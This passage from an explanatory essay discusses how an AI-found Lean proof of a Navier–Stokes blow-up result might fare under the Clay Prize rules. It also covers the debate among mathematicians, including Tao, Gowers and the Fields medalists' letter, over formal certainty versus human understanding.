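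A Lean proof could help most with the first step. Clay can relax its conditions for a publication if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. An expert who had read the formal statement and rerun the check could give that advice quickly, without first fully understanding the vortex. Somebody would still have to publish the solution in a form that Clay accepts. OpenAI couldn't send Clay a link to its repository instead, because Clay doesn't take direct submissions or consider supplementary material from authors.

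The Lean proof counts only indirectly in the third step, where Clay has to judge whether mathematicians accept the result. The code alone doesn't show that they do, but it gives them a strong reason to, and their reactions so far suggest that it has persuaded them. The committee in the fourth step could then spend less time looking for errors and more on whether the theorem answers the official question.

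The Clay Institute's rules make no exception to the two-year wait for a Lean proof. Much of the point of waiting is to let hidden errors come to light. An error in the theorem is now unlikely, but the written proof could still contain errors, because Lean checked an argument that differs from it in places. The wait also leaves time to decide who deserves credit. Clay pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can recommend including the people behind them in the award. Fefferman told Quanta that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the strategy of building singular flows with a force.

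Clay's two-year waiting period hasn't started, because OpenAI published the paper on its own website and no journal appears to have accepted it. If a journal published it in January 2027, Clay could award a prize in January 2029 at the earliest. By then, Clay may also have to consider Buckmaster and Alpöge's unforced blow-up, which also proves C.

OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Next Web argued that a company with an unambiguous solution would want the million dollars, and took OpenAI's decision as the clearest available sign of how it rates its result against Clay's criteria. That inference is weak, because Statement C explicitly allows a smooth force and the prize is less than the cost of the computing, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put at several million dollars.

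Clay takes no submissions, so nobody "claims" the prize in the usual sense. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Clay awarded him the prize in 2010, under earlier rules, and he turned it down. Whether OpenAI submits its proof to a journal matters more than whether it wants the money, and it hasn't announced any plans. It's also unclear who would receive the prize for a proof found by an AI model. The rules refer to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests that Clay expected a human winner.

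### Certainty without understanding

Three months before OpenAI's release, a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration says mathematical proof is valuable because it gives the highest degree of certainty that a conclusion is true and helps people understand why. OpenAI's Lean proof provides that certainty, but its 230,000 lines of code do very little to help people understand why the result is true.

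Alper and colleagues encourage authors to supply formal proofs where feasible, and they suggest that mathematical organizations insist on formal verification when appropriate. But they also want human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. They warn that translation between human and computer-encoded concepts can go wrong. Such errors underlie both bad formal statements and the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found. They also want results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed venues, because press releases and blog posts can't replace review.

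OpenAI's release met some of these standards. It included a written paper, and anyone can check the Lean code with free software, which fits the Leiden principle that nobody should need proprietary equipment to understand a proof. But OpenAI has not released the model that found the proof, and it announced the result through a press call and a page on its website.

In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (June 2026), Michael Harris, one of the declaration's authors, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. Peter Scholze expressed the same view in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, one of Lean's best-known successes, began because Scholze wanted to be sure of one of his own proofs, so he evidently doesn't think that wanting certainty conflicts with wanting understanding.

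On 11 September, Scholze, Tao and 23 other Fields medalists published a sharper statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came out of a week of discussions, and they did not wait for a wider consultation because they considered the matter urgent, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service 第一财经. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in an OpenAI promotional video.

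The medalists accept that AI models can now solve important open problems, but they argue that solving problems was only ever a proxy for developing and sharing new ideas. A person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until it could go into a textbook, which sometimes took decades. AI companies use the number of solved problems as a benchmark, so they have an incentive to produce solutions without new ideas or the work of explaining them. The medalists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

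A theorem proved in Lean is about as clear an example of a "true" statement as there is. The medalists' worry therefore applies to the Lean proof even if every line is correct, and better verification would not address it.

Tao had applied the argument to this problem before OpenAI solved it. In Mastodon posts on 3 September, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution generated mainly by AI might spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. Tao valued the problem less for its answer, which has little practical use, than for the work people would do to solve it. Tao told The New York Times (2026), in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, that letting AI solve problems is like having machines lift weights for you at the gym.

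### Does certainty free people to study the ideas?

Gowers (2026), also a Fields medalist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences of 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 12 and 18, which differ by 6. For nth powers, taking differences n times always gives n factorial, which is 6 for cubes. Gowers got no closer to a proof but understood such differences much better when they came up at school.

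Gowers rejects ranking understanding above solutions. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have it the other way round, and Gowers thinks the subject has benefited from both. For the first kind, learning that fluids can blow up is valuable in itself. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but no payment from the company. Gowers's group in Cambridge studies how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do it, and AI has removed one of the main reasons for that research.

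The medalists' own standards also give a reason to use Lean. Experts normally spend months looking for a mistake in a proof like this one, and they may not want to do that until they know the result is true. Once Lean has checked the proof, they can go straight to studying the ideas, dropping unnecessary steps, and trying variations.

But many experts learn a proof by looking for mistakes in it. After Perelman's papers appeared, several teams wrote long, detailed accounts of them, partly to check that the argument was complete. A Lean proof removes that reason for writing such accounts. Readers of Fortnow's post disagreed over the comparison with Perelman. One asked whether Perelman had advanced science or just solved the problem, and another answered that his new techniques for Ricci flow, a way of smoothing out curved spaces, had found other uses. Only people who study OpenAI's techniques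 can find out whether they have other uses too.

Lei and Ren wrote their two-part account of the construction and their simplified proof after Lean had already established the theorem, so knowing the theorem was true didn't end interest in how the proof works. But they are experts who could already read such a paper. Tao's gym argument is mostly about people who are learning to do research, and three months is too short to see the effect on them.

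The rival proof shows how much a human explanation can add to a Lean file. Within hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) gave their Lean formalization one sentence on Mastodon and spent the rest of the post on their ideas, some of which Buckmaster had explained by phone. Tao called this "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction to the existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially, until it dominates the flow just before the blow-up and the next one can be added. The corrections barely affect the slower parts, which keeps the construction manageable. Less than an hour later, Tao posted a longer exposition, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026).

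Someone who reads that paragraph knows what to try on another equation. Extracting the same idea from thousands of lines of Lean would be very tedious, although AI models could probably help.

With Matei Coiculescu and a lot of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge eventually wrote the kind of paper they had wanted to write in September, a human-readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force. They also formalized it in Lean. Tao (2026) announced the proof on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, together with two even bigger results. He listed the three in order of how "digested" they were, with the Euler proof first and unforced Navier–Stokes second. All three had Lean proofs, so formal verification could not determine the order.
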